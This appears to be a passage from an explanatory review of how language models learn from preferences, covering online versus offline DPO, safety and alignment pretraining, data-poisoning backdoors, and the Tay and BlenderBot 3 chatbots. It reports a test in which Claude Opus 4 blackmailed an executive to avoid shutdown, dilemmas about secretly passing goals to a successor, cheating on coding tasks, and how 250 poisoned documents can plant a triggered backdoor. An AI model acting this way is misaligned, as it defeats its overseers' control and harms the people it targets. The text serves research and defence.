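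Another possibility is that online training makes the computation easier. Extra samples might help even if they are redundant, just as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even when the original squares already determine the solution. If so, adding more samples should raise the win rate further. The researchers added the posts from the SFT stage to the online training set, nearly tripling its size. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

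The variety of the training data does not seem to be the main reason online training helps. The Reddit comparisons involve summaries from many different models, and this variety might help a reward model more than a policy. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower set in which the SFT model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o picked the better one. Offline DPO on this set reached 56.8%, and a further online round raised it to 65.2%. This gain of 8.4 points is close to the 9.6 points in the main experiment.

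The same test gives some support to the coverage argument, though. When the stored comparisons were between the model's own answers, an online round applied directly to the SFT model reached 58.8%, only 2 points better than offline DPO, down from the original 6-point gap. The researchers find this unsurprising, since the online arm was then little more than a relabelling of the same kind of answers. But it suggests that part of the gap in the main experiment came from whose answers were compared.

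The remaining rival explanation is that separate reward models are better at judging unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues found that they are, but that they are also better at judging familiar ones. On comparisons held out of training, the smaller reward model gave the raters' choices a probability of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for the reward implied by a DPO policy of the same size. Guessing would score 0.5. The reward model also did better when the researchers used each reward to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. These results don't explain why two copies of one network, trained on the same comparisons, should differ in how well they predict the raters' choices.

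### Judging may be simpler to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that a reward model is easier to learn than a policy. Many problems have a generation–verification gap, which means that recognising a good solution is simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, learning to judge routes requires only some examples in which a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall beats one that doesn't, whereas learning to walk the maze requires the right direction at every junction.

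A policy writes one token at a time, so every token is a junction. In the case without a reference model, the value of a possible next token is

value(token) = log of the sum of exp(reward) over every complete answer that begins with the text so far plus that token

and the policy should choose each token with probability proportional to exp(value). A reward model only has to score finished answers. A policy has to know, at each step, the combined worth of everything that could follow. DPO's implied reward is a sum of terms for individual tokens, so fitting it to the comparisons means learning these values directly, which is as hard as learning to write.

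This alone doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, because networks of the same size can still express the same scores. Swamy and colleagues add that large neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. With limited ratings, the reward model therefore finds a fairly simple rule that fits them, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy that is best according to this rule. Offline training has to search among all policies, including the many that fit the stored comparisons but aren't the best for any simple rule. They also prove that offline training would match RLHF if it could be restricted to policies that are best for simple rules, but they know of no practical way to impose this restriction other than training a reward model and optimising against it.

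Their evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them comes from varying the sizes of the two models. When a policy with 6.9 billion parameters wrote several summaries and a reward model picked one, a much smaller reward model did almost as well as one the same size as the policy. Using a larger policy brought a clear benefit, but using a reward model larger than the policy did not.

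If the explanation is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks, neither of which used human preferences:

| Task | Source of the comparisons | Measure | Offline DPO | Offline DPO, then online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-word summaries | GPT-4o | Win rate | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| Summaries scored by word overlap | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L score | 0.354 | 0.352 |

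Writing only two words takes hardly any planning, so it is about as simple as judging them. In the second task, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a hidden human-written summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. To predict this score well, a reward model would need the hidden summary, and a model that had it could copy it out. Online training gained almost nothing on either task. The second task still had room for improvement, since another offline pass raised the score to 0.358.

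These results fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so the stored comparisons cover more of them, and the coverage argument also predicts a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L task, the SFT model had written the stored summaries, which also improves coverage. A reward model without access to the hidden summary gives poor guidance, regardless of why online training normally helps.

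The theory also predicts that the gap will vanish once there are enough ratings to teach the policy everything directly. In the earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues varied the share of the comparisons they used and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. They take this to mean that closing the gap in summarisation would need far more ratings than the dataset contains. They say their explanation has the least evidence against it. They also suggest, but have not tested, that the gap should be larger on longer tasks that need more planning.

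The same reasoning applies to wrong ratings. A reward model may need fewer comparisons to learn "longer is better" than "this summary is faithful to the post", because the first rule is simpler. Online training may therefore be more sensitive to simple mistakes that many raters share, such as rewarding copied sentences, for the same reason that it gets more out of good ratings.

### How fresh the answers need to be

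Swamy and colleagues had the policy write its 25 summaries per post only at the start of each online round. By the end of the round, the model was learning from summaries that an earlier version of it had written. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta tested how much this matters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the training answers.

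They did this on two kinds of task. For mathematics problems, a program compared the model's final answer with the correct one. For a sample of requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers. The table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 judges the answers.

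| Updates to the copy that writes answers | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Every 100 steps (DPO) | 58.9 | – |
| Every 10 steps (DPO) | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Every 5 steps (DPO) | – | 78.7 |
| Every step (DPO and GRPO) | 58.1–58.7 | 75.2–83.1 |

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. On the user requests it scored 75.2%, compared with 83.1% for fully online DPO. The standard errors are between 1 and 2 points, so the mathematics results don't show that updating at every step is better than updating every hundred steps. Occasional updates gave nearly all of the benefit on both tasks. They are also more efficient, because many machines can generate answers in parallel without waiting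 for the latest version of the model.

The two studies use the word "offline" differently. For Lanchantin and colleagues, offline training means that the starting model writes answers, a reward model or program scores them, and the model then trains on this fixed set. Swamy and colleagues call almost exactly the same procedure an online round. So the jump from 53.2% to over 80% on user requests comes on top of any benefit from having a separate judge. The theory that judging is simpler than writing doesn't explain this gain by itself, since the same reward model ranked the answers in both cases. The coverage argument explains it more naturally, since a fixed set covers the policy's answers less and less well as training changes them.

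However, no human judged any of these models. The researchers used Athene-RM-8B both to train the models on user requests and to choose which saved version of each to test, so the result depends on how closely GPT-4's judgments match people's. Training on a mixture of mathematics and user requests also produced better answers to the requests than training on the requests alone, which suggests that training with checkable rewards can also improve performance on other tasks.

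### Evidence from tasks with checkable answers

Much of the recent argument for sampling comes from tasks where a program can check the answers, without human preferences. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on tasks that included navigating streets from images. Models trained by reinforcement learning coped when the rules or appearance of a task changed, whereas SFT models had mostly learned the rules they had trained on. The reinforcement learning still started from an SFT model, because without SFT the format of the answers was too unstable for it to achieve these gains.

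Later work has questioned whether the weakness comes from SFT itself or from its training examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap. It also cites earlier findings that relatively small models can learn to reason better by imitating a stronger model's answers than by doing reinforcement learning themselves.

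*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much models forget when they learn a new task through reinforcement learning or SFT. The experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Each method was used to train dozens of models with different settings, and the comparison was between those that did equally well on the new task. The reinforcement learning models kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, on tests including general knowledge, truthfulness and programming. The SFT models lost a good deal, most of all after training on mathematics.

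How much a model forgot depended on how far it had moved from the original model, measured by KL divergence on the new task. A curve based on this divergence alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

To see why reinforcement learning moves a model less, suppose a program checks answers to the Australian capital question and accepts "Canberra" with or without the remark about Sydney. The reference model gives the plain answer with probability 0.3 and the longer one with probability 0.1. The always-correct policy closest to the reference keeps this ratio, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and a KL divergence of 0.9 from the reference. If every written example includes the remark, SFT pushes the model towards giving only the longer answer, which is also always correct but has a KL divergence of 2.3. In a simplified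 setting, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning converges to the closest correct policy even without a KL penalty, because it only reweights answers the model already gives.

Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in that it lowers the probability of wrong answers, and another group had credited this for the reduced forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested methods with and without this feature, on both sampled and stored answers. The methods that sampled from the current model caused less forgetting, whether or not they lowered the probability of wrong answers.

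This advantage may not carry over to training on human preferences. InstructGPT lost far more reading comprehension in RLHF than in SFT, until the researchers mixed in pretraining text. This doesn't directly conflict with the advantage, because they applied RLHF on top of SFT and didn't match the two versions for performance on the new task. But a learned reward model can keep giving higher scores as the policy moves further from where it started, whereas a policy trained on a correctness check has nothing more to gain once its answers are correct.

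Shenfeld and colleagues also showed that training on the right fixed set of examples can match or beat reinforcement learning. In the image experiment, they calculated which correct labels would require the smallest change to the original model. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, SFT on examples written by a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. A fixed data set can therefore provide the benefit of sampling, but somebody first has to sample from a model and check its answers to find out what the data set should contain.

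## Teaching behaviour through the training corpus

Shenfeld and colleagues matched reinforcement learning by training on a fixed data set, but they first had to sample from a model and check its answers. Developers can also improve fixed data by judging text that people have already written. If they do this before pretraining, the model learns from the judgements along with the text, and nobody has to rate the model's answers.

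### Scoring text before training

A model trained on web text learns to produce insults, private details and sloppy code, because the web contains them. Removing such text is the obvious remedy, but it also removes information. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared filtering with methods that keep the bad text and label it. Their best all-round method, conditional training, has five steps:

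1. Split every document into sentences, or into lines if it is computer code.
2. Score each piece with an automatic judge.
3. Put a marker meaning "good" before each piece that reaches a threshold, and a marker meaning "bad" before the others.
4. Pretrain the model on the marked text in the usual way.
5. When using the model, start its output with the "good" marker.

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model the mixture of good and bad text in the corpus:

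P(text) = P(good) × P(text | good) + P(bad) × P(text | bad)

Conditional training lets developers sample from P(text | good) alone, although the model has learned from all of the text.

Suppose 60% of the statements about Australia's capital in a corpus name Sydney and 40% name Canberra, and the judge is right 95% of the time. The judge correctly marks 38% of all the statements as "good" and mistakenly marks another 3%, which name Sydney. After the "good" marker, the model answers "Canberra" 38/41 of the time, or about 93%. If the judge mistakes Sydney for the capital and is just as consistent, the model answers "Sydney" about 97% of the time. Mistaken judges therefore pose the same risk when they judge a corpus as when they rate answers.

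These experiments used programs as a substitute for human preferences. One classified toxic comments, one detected personal information, and one checked the style of Python code. Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. On the toxicity task, the classifier gave text from an ordinary model an average toxicity probability of 0.0141, which conditional training reduced to 0.0011.

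Filtering, which dropped low-scoring documents and repeated the rest, was competitive with conditional training and beat it on Python style. But on Python style and personal information, filtering moved the models' output further from that of larger OpenAI models than any other method did. The researchers used this distance as a rough measure of lost ability. Conditional training matched ordinary pretraining on language tests but did worse on programming problems, and its output was slightly less varied.

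The researchers also tested whether the scores work as well when introduced later, by pretraining models normally and using the scores only for the last half or last tenth of the training text. The detector found 1.3 items of personal information per thousand characters of output when scores were used throughout, 1.8 when they were used for the last half, and 2.3 when they were used for the last tenth. Using scores from the start also made it harder to draw out personal information deliberately. When another model searched for prompts that would do this, it needed ten rounds to get as much from the early-scored model as it got from a late-scored one in a single round. However, the search kept finding more effective prompts for every model.

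These results show that using judgements of text in pretraining can help more than using them in later fine-tuning, but they don't show that scoring a corpus beats RLHF, because the fine-tuning was supervised. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. The programs that scored the training text also graded the models, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce text that those programs score well.

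### Rewriting harmful text

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) went further and changed the text itself. The researchers had a GPT-4 model score samples of web pages for harmfulness, then used the scores to train classifiers to score the rest. Human ratings influenced this process indirectly, because GPT-4 had been trained partly with RLHF.

A smaller language model then rewrote moderately harmful passages to add explanations and context. For example, a page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The worst passages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and the researchers turned these dialogues into articles with moral lessons. The researchers also scattered a warning marker through unsafe passages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure can drop the continuations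 most likely to lead to that marker.

The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of this data, then trained them all to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Every model then refused nearly all such requests. Differences appeared after they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
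|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| With warning markers as well (full method) | 8.4% |

Refusals learned only in fine-tuning were easy to lose. When the researchers introduced the warning marker during instruction training rather than during pretraining, the rate after the mathematics training was about 30%.

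Training on only the safest text made models less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. Another possible reason is that the filtered corpus was less varied. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried introducing safety changes to the corpus after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training tokens. Models were often most robust when the changes began after 20% or 60%, especially after fine-tuning on harmless data. Starting at the beginning worked better when the researchers also steered the model towards safe text as it wrote.

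### Text about how AI behaves

Some text may influence a model because it describes similar systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 monitored the email of a fictional company. The model discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and tried to blackmail him. Anthropic traces this behaviour to science fiction in the training corpus.

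Outsiders can't check that diagnosis, because they would need to retrain Claude without the stories. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on smaller models. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they replaced about 9% of the pretraining data to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, which made up about 1% of the data. These documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

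The test had 4,174 questions that addressed the model as an AI assistant and gave it two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give the successor the developers' goals or secretly pass on the model's own. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write the questions from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions.

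| Text about AI in the corpus | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is the more informative result because the model was not trained on any documents written for those questions. Filtering also helped here, although it backfired for Maini and colleagues. They measured whether a model would help a user do harm, and a model may need training data about harmful requests to refuse them. Tice and colleagues measured how a model predicts an AI will behave.

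Tice and colleagues then trained all four models with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 comparisons. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model given stories of well-behaved AI. The model given stories of badly behaved AI ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, so bad examples in a corpus don't always make the finished model worse.

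Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of training before SFT gave most of the benefit, with a final rate of 15.2% compared with 13.2% when training included them throughout. A developer can therefore try the method on an existing model, which takes much less compute than training a new one. The method lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

There are two main reasons for caution. First, choosing between two written options is much easier than acting well over a long task. Second, the safety examples in the later training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas the questions were about deception and seeking power. SFT or DPO aimed at deception and power-seeking might have closed the gap.

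### How well the lessons hold up

Results on larger models have been mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Midtraining is a stage after pretraining in which a model continues to predict text, but from a more selective set of documents. The researchers midtrained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' stories about good AI and another on 230,000 of their stories about bad AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but no safety training.

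On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models still differed in the expected order, though by less. In most tests of conversation, the model trained on good stories and the one trained on bad stories scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on no stories. OpenAI suggests that training on stories about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more salient, however the stories end. When the models acted on their own, including on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, the three had similar average scores.

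In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training overrides what a model learned from documents. They invented a game in which the model chooses a ship's crew for a trading run. Their documents described dispatchers who either followed a charter of seven rules or chose the cheapest crew. They trained the largest model, which had about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of these documents, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice.

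In new cases where the two conflicted, the model trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still described the rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before, so asking the model about its principles would not have revealed the change.

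Models generalise poorly from rules given without examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the seven rules. The model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of those two rules with descriptions of the rules.

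Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a 26-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the ambiguous examples, reading about the charter raised the rate of charter-following by 34 points. With reinforcement learning on the same kind of case and no written reasoning, the increase was only 8 points. Either motive would have earned the reward, so the reward did not push the model to abandon the charter. When the researchers allowed the model to reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheaper crew.

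Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* offers more encouraging evidence. Training Claude on prompts like those in the blackmail tests reduced blackmail but did not improve its results in a separate assessment of its behaviour. Training on texts that looked nothing like the tests did improve those results. The texts were stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient, and teaching Claude to explain why some actions were preferable worked better.

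*Announcing Geodesic Research*, from the group behind the experiments of Tice and colleagues, objects that Anthropic has not given enough detail for others to repeat its work. If Anthropic's result holds, it may differ from OpenAI's because the two companies used different documents. OpenAI used only fictional scenarios and deliberately left out safety training. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining helps most when later examples support the same behaviour.

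### How many examples are enough

*LIMA* (2023) made the best-known case for training on few examples. It claimed that about a thousand carefully chosen answers are enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant, because pretraining has already taught it nearly everything it needs.

Later experiments support part of this claim. In the trading game, 164 examples were enough to decide which of two learned behaviours the model displayed. InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 demonstrations also worked better than about a million examples from public tasks. But a small set leaves out most of the situations a model will encounter, and the trading model often failed to apply rules that its examples omitted. The refusals that Maini and colleagues taught by fine-tuning also wore off after further fine-tuning on mathematics.

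Developers now tend to use far more examples than the thousand in *LIMA*. The SFT collection that Tice and colleagues took from OLMo 3, an openly documented model, has about two million conversations, including some 150,000 about safety. A thousand good answers may teach a model the form of a helpful reply, but they can't show it how to handle that range of requests.

### Poisoned documents

The strongest practical objection to relying on web text is that anyone can write it. An attacker might publish documents that give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Earlier researchers assumed that attackers would need to control a fixed share of the corpus, for example 0.1%. Larger models would then be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more documents.

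In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They pretrained 72 models, including repeats, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise.

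A hundred documents did not work, but 250 did at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the tokens would have had to place about 155,000 documents of the same length.

One likely explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text. The trigger probably helps as well, because clean documents don't contain it and so give the model no reason to unlearn the response. By contrast, documents meant to make a model call Sydney the capital of Australia in every conversation would have to compete with all the pages that name Canberra.

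In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish an attack's efficiency (how much data it needs) from its persistence (how well it survives later changes such as further training). Souly and colleagues provide strong evidence of efficiency, but much less of persistence. When they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour. Their main experiments measured whether the model produced gibberish during pretraining, so they don't show that a backdoor would survive SFT and RLHF.

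Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But the researchers placed those examples directly in the fine-tuning set, which an outsider could not do just by publishing a web page.

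Anyone can publish documents on the web to influence a model, but the developer has to collect them and they have to get past its filters. Rating answers requires being hired by the developer, but each rater then has a large influence. If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had divided the ranking equally, each would have judged answers to about 830 prompts. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied this route less. Products that train on user feedback are more exposed, because anyone with an account can contribute.

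One advantage of a corpus is that developers have time to search and filter it before training. If they later find a problem, they can identify the documents responsible and train again. But finding 250 documents among hundreds of billions of tokens is very hard if nobody knows the trigger. A corpus can also steer a model badly without an attacker. The people whose writing about AI raised the rate of bad choices from 31% to 45% presumably did not intend that effect.

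### Errors that appear only after training

The scores Korbak and colleagues used in training covered only text that people had already written. A trained model also makes its own errors, such as inventing a detail when it summarises a document written after developers assembled the corpus. Scores on old text can make invented details less likely in general, but someone has to see the model's answer and recognise what is wrong with it to identify that particular error.

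Developers can try to anticipate errors, as Maini and colleagues did by writing refusals and Tice and colleagues did by writing about AI dilemmas. They can also test a model, write new documents about the faults they find and train it again. Anthropic wrote its stories about admirable AI systems in response to behaviour it had seen in tests. The stories were fixed data, but the decision to write them depended on people judging what the model did. A released model that learns only from fixed data will keep making an error until its developers repeat this process, even if thousands of users have pointed it out.

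## Tay and BlenderBot 3: chatbots that learned from the public

Users see a chatbot's errors as they happen, so a developer can try to correct a released model by learning from its users. Microsoft's Tay is the best-known failure of this approach, but Microsoft released few details of how the bot learned. Meta's BlenderBot 3 is much more informative because Meta published the conversations, the users' votes and the results of training on them.

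### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, with the persona of a young American woman. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*. Tay soon began posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft switched it off after 16 hours, according to WBUR's *Good Bot, Bad Bot* (2023). Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), in which Peter Lee of Microsoft Research admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

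Some of Tay's offensive posts involved no learning. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human-like chatbot* (2016), Microsoft found that if a user tweeted "repeat after me", Tay would repost whatever came next. A bot can copy text on request without changing, and Microsoft could have prevented those posts by removing the command.

Copying doesn't explain everything Tay wrote. Tay sent a reporter for MIT Technology Review an abusive sentence about Taylor Swift in an exchange about summarising a Wikipedia entry. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* also describes a bot that began by parroting users and later produced offensive posts of its own. Tay may have picked these up from users' tweets, or from text it had learned before its release. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, class Tay as "learning software",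 which changes its own program in response to its interactions. They argue that developers who expose such software to the public take on an extra burden of care. But it isn't publicly known what, if anything, changed inside Tay during those 16 hours.

Tay was not an example of RLHF. Christiano and colleagues published the modern version of that method a year after Tay's release, and accounts of Tay describe people talking to it rather than scoring its replies. If Tay did learn from tweets, it was probably imitating them. That would make its training closer to training on fixed data, except that hostile strangers were still writing the data and nobody had time to filter it.

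### BlenderBot 3's public trial

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *BlenderBot 3* as a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and keep notes about the person it was talking to. They had fine-tuned it on conversations with crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. They also wanted data from the public because crowdworkers are expensive and may not ask for the things real users want.

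The researchers cite Tay as an example of what hostile users can do. BlenderBot 3 therefore didn't learn while it talked. Meta planned to collect conversations, filter them and retrain the model in large batches, so Meta could inspect the data before training, as a developer can with a corpus. A separate safety classifier, a program that detects offensive messages, also checked each reply before the user saw it. If the classifier flagged a reply, the bot changed the subject.

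Some offensive replies still got through. Research director Joelle Pineau called them "painful to see" in an update to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta AI's post announcing the chatbot. By then the public had held 70,000 conversations with the bot, and users had flagged 0.11% of its messages as inappropriate.

Users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beside each message. A thumbs-down opened a list of reasons, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical". Before the launch, Meta's researchers had compared this kind of feedback with more detailed kinds, using crowdworkers in place of the public. Thumbs helped, but the model improved more when people also corrected the particular step that had failed, for example by giving a better search query. The crowdworkers judged 49.3% of replies good from the starting model, SeeKeR, an earlier chatbot with 3 billion parameters. This rose to 52.2% with training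 on better replies that people had written, 55.5% with the best method for learning from thumbs, 56.7% with corrections to the failed step, and 59.1% with those corrections and thumbs combined. On an older chatbot, written replies worked better than thumbs.

### Who used it

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that people who agreed to share their data held over 353,000 conversations with BlenderBot 3 and left more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. Its detailed analysis covers about 228,000 of these conversations, from the first three and a half months. In that period, 31% of users gave some feedback, but they voted on fewer than one in twenty of the bot's messages.

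The researchers reported that about 30% of participants held "adversarial" conversations, in which they tried to trick the bot or sent it abuse. The researchers had no direct way to know what people intended, so they ran the safety classifier over each conversation and called it adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages. In a conversation of fewer than 20 messages, a single flag was enough. By this rule, 26% of the conversations in the detailed analysis were adversarial. The share would have been 42% with a threshold of 2%, and 47% with a threshold of 1%. The researchers call the split "relatively arbitrary", so the 30% figure doesn't reliably measure how many people set out to misuse the bot.

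Users did behave differently in ordinary and adversarial conversations. Crowdworkers judged a sample of about 13,000 messages, with three people voting on each. They rated 75% of users' messages as good in ordinary conversations but only about 45% in adversarial ones. They rated the bot's messages as good 85% of the time in ordinary conversations and 77% in adversarial ones.

Since the bot's messages were better on average than its users', imitating the users should make it worse. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with a 3-billion-parameter version. When they trained it on everything users had typed, the share of its replies that an automatic judge scored as good fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. Training it on the bot's own past messages raised the share slightly, to 84.2%. If Tay learned by imitating the people who tweeted at it, it learned from them in the way that made this bot worse.

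Users' hostility also depended on publicity. Before the launch, Meta had tried the bot on a small group recruited through advertisements, and far fewer of them were adversarial. After the press coverage, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics or about Meta and its chief executive.

### How reliable the buttons were

To check the votes, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge messages that users had already voted on. The table shows the percentage that crowdworkers considered good.

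| User's reaction to the bot's message | All conversations | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 82.5 | 84.8 | 76.6 |
| Liked | 89.7 | 91.7 | 80.9 |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 45.8 | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| Disliked as off topic | 38.4 | 38.8 | 35.6 |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 53.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Disliked for another reason | 70.5 | 71.1 | 65.9 |

A dislike was much more informative than a like, even though crowdworkers often disagreed with dislikes. They agreed with 90% of the likes but considered 46% of the messages marked "inappropriate" to be good. Most of the bot's messages were good anyway, and the odds that a message without a vote was good were about 4.7 to 1. A like improved those odds by a factor of less than 2, whereas an "inappropriate" vote reduced them by a factor of 5.6 and an "off topic" vote by a factor of 7.6.

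Users who disagreed with the crowdworkers may still have been right, because they knew what they had meant to ask, while the crowdworkers were reading strangers' conversations. Xu and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that conversations are hard to judge.

Votes from adversarial conversations were not much worse than the rest. Crowdworkers agreed less often with the likes, but slightly more often with the "off topic" and "nonsensical" votes. The researchers conclude that much of this feedback was genuine, so someone who insults a chatbot may still vote honestly on its replies.

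### Telling helpers from trolls

Some users lie, and a developer who trains on votes needs a way to find them. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built a test for this called SafetyMix. They took messages that crowdworkers had labelled as safe or unsafe and divided them among imaginary users, about ten each. Half of the users were "helpers", who kept the correct labels, and half were "trolls", who reversed 80% of theirs in the main test. A classifier trained on 200 of these messages made errors on 4% of a clean test set when every user was a helper, and on 31% when half were trolls.

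All the filters they tried, apart from one that adjusts the training loss, look for labels that are inconsistent with the rest of the data:

1. Divide the labelled messages into several parts.
2. Train a classifier on all but one part, and have it predict the labels in the part left out.
3. Repeat this for each part, then compare the predictions with the labels that users gave.

One filter removes each message whose label differs from the prediction, and another removes every message from users whose labels differ too often. The researchers also combined the two, first removing the worst users and then the suspicious messages from those who remained.

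A gentler version gives every message a score:

score = α × f(this message) + (1 − α) × average f of the user's other messages

Here f is the probability that the classifier gives to the label the user chose, and α is the weight given to the message itself. Suppose α is 0.5 and the filter removes any message that scores below 0.5. A helper correctly labels a subtle insult as unsafe, but the classifier misses the insult and gives that label a probability of only 0.3. If the helper's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.6 and the filter keeps the message. If a troll's label has a probability of 0.6 but the troll's other labels average 0.3, the score is 0.45 and the filter removes the message. A filter that scored each message on its own would have wrongly removed the helper's message and kept the troll's.

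The table gives the classifier's error rate, in per cent, after different kinds of filtering. The last column gives the error rate a perfect filter would achieve.

| The other half of the users | No filter | Remove messages | Remove users | Remove both | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also helpers | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Reverse 80% of labels | 31 | 19 | 23 | 12 | 8 |
| The same, on difficult messages | 29 | 18 | 23 | 11 | 5 |
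| Label at random 80% of the time | 16 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Call everything safe | 21 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Call everything unsafe | 22 | 21 | 21 | 10 | 5 |
| Send only subtle unsafe messages, and call them safe | 21 | 31 | 38 | 28 | 5 |

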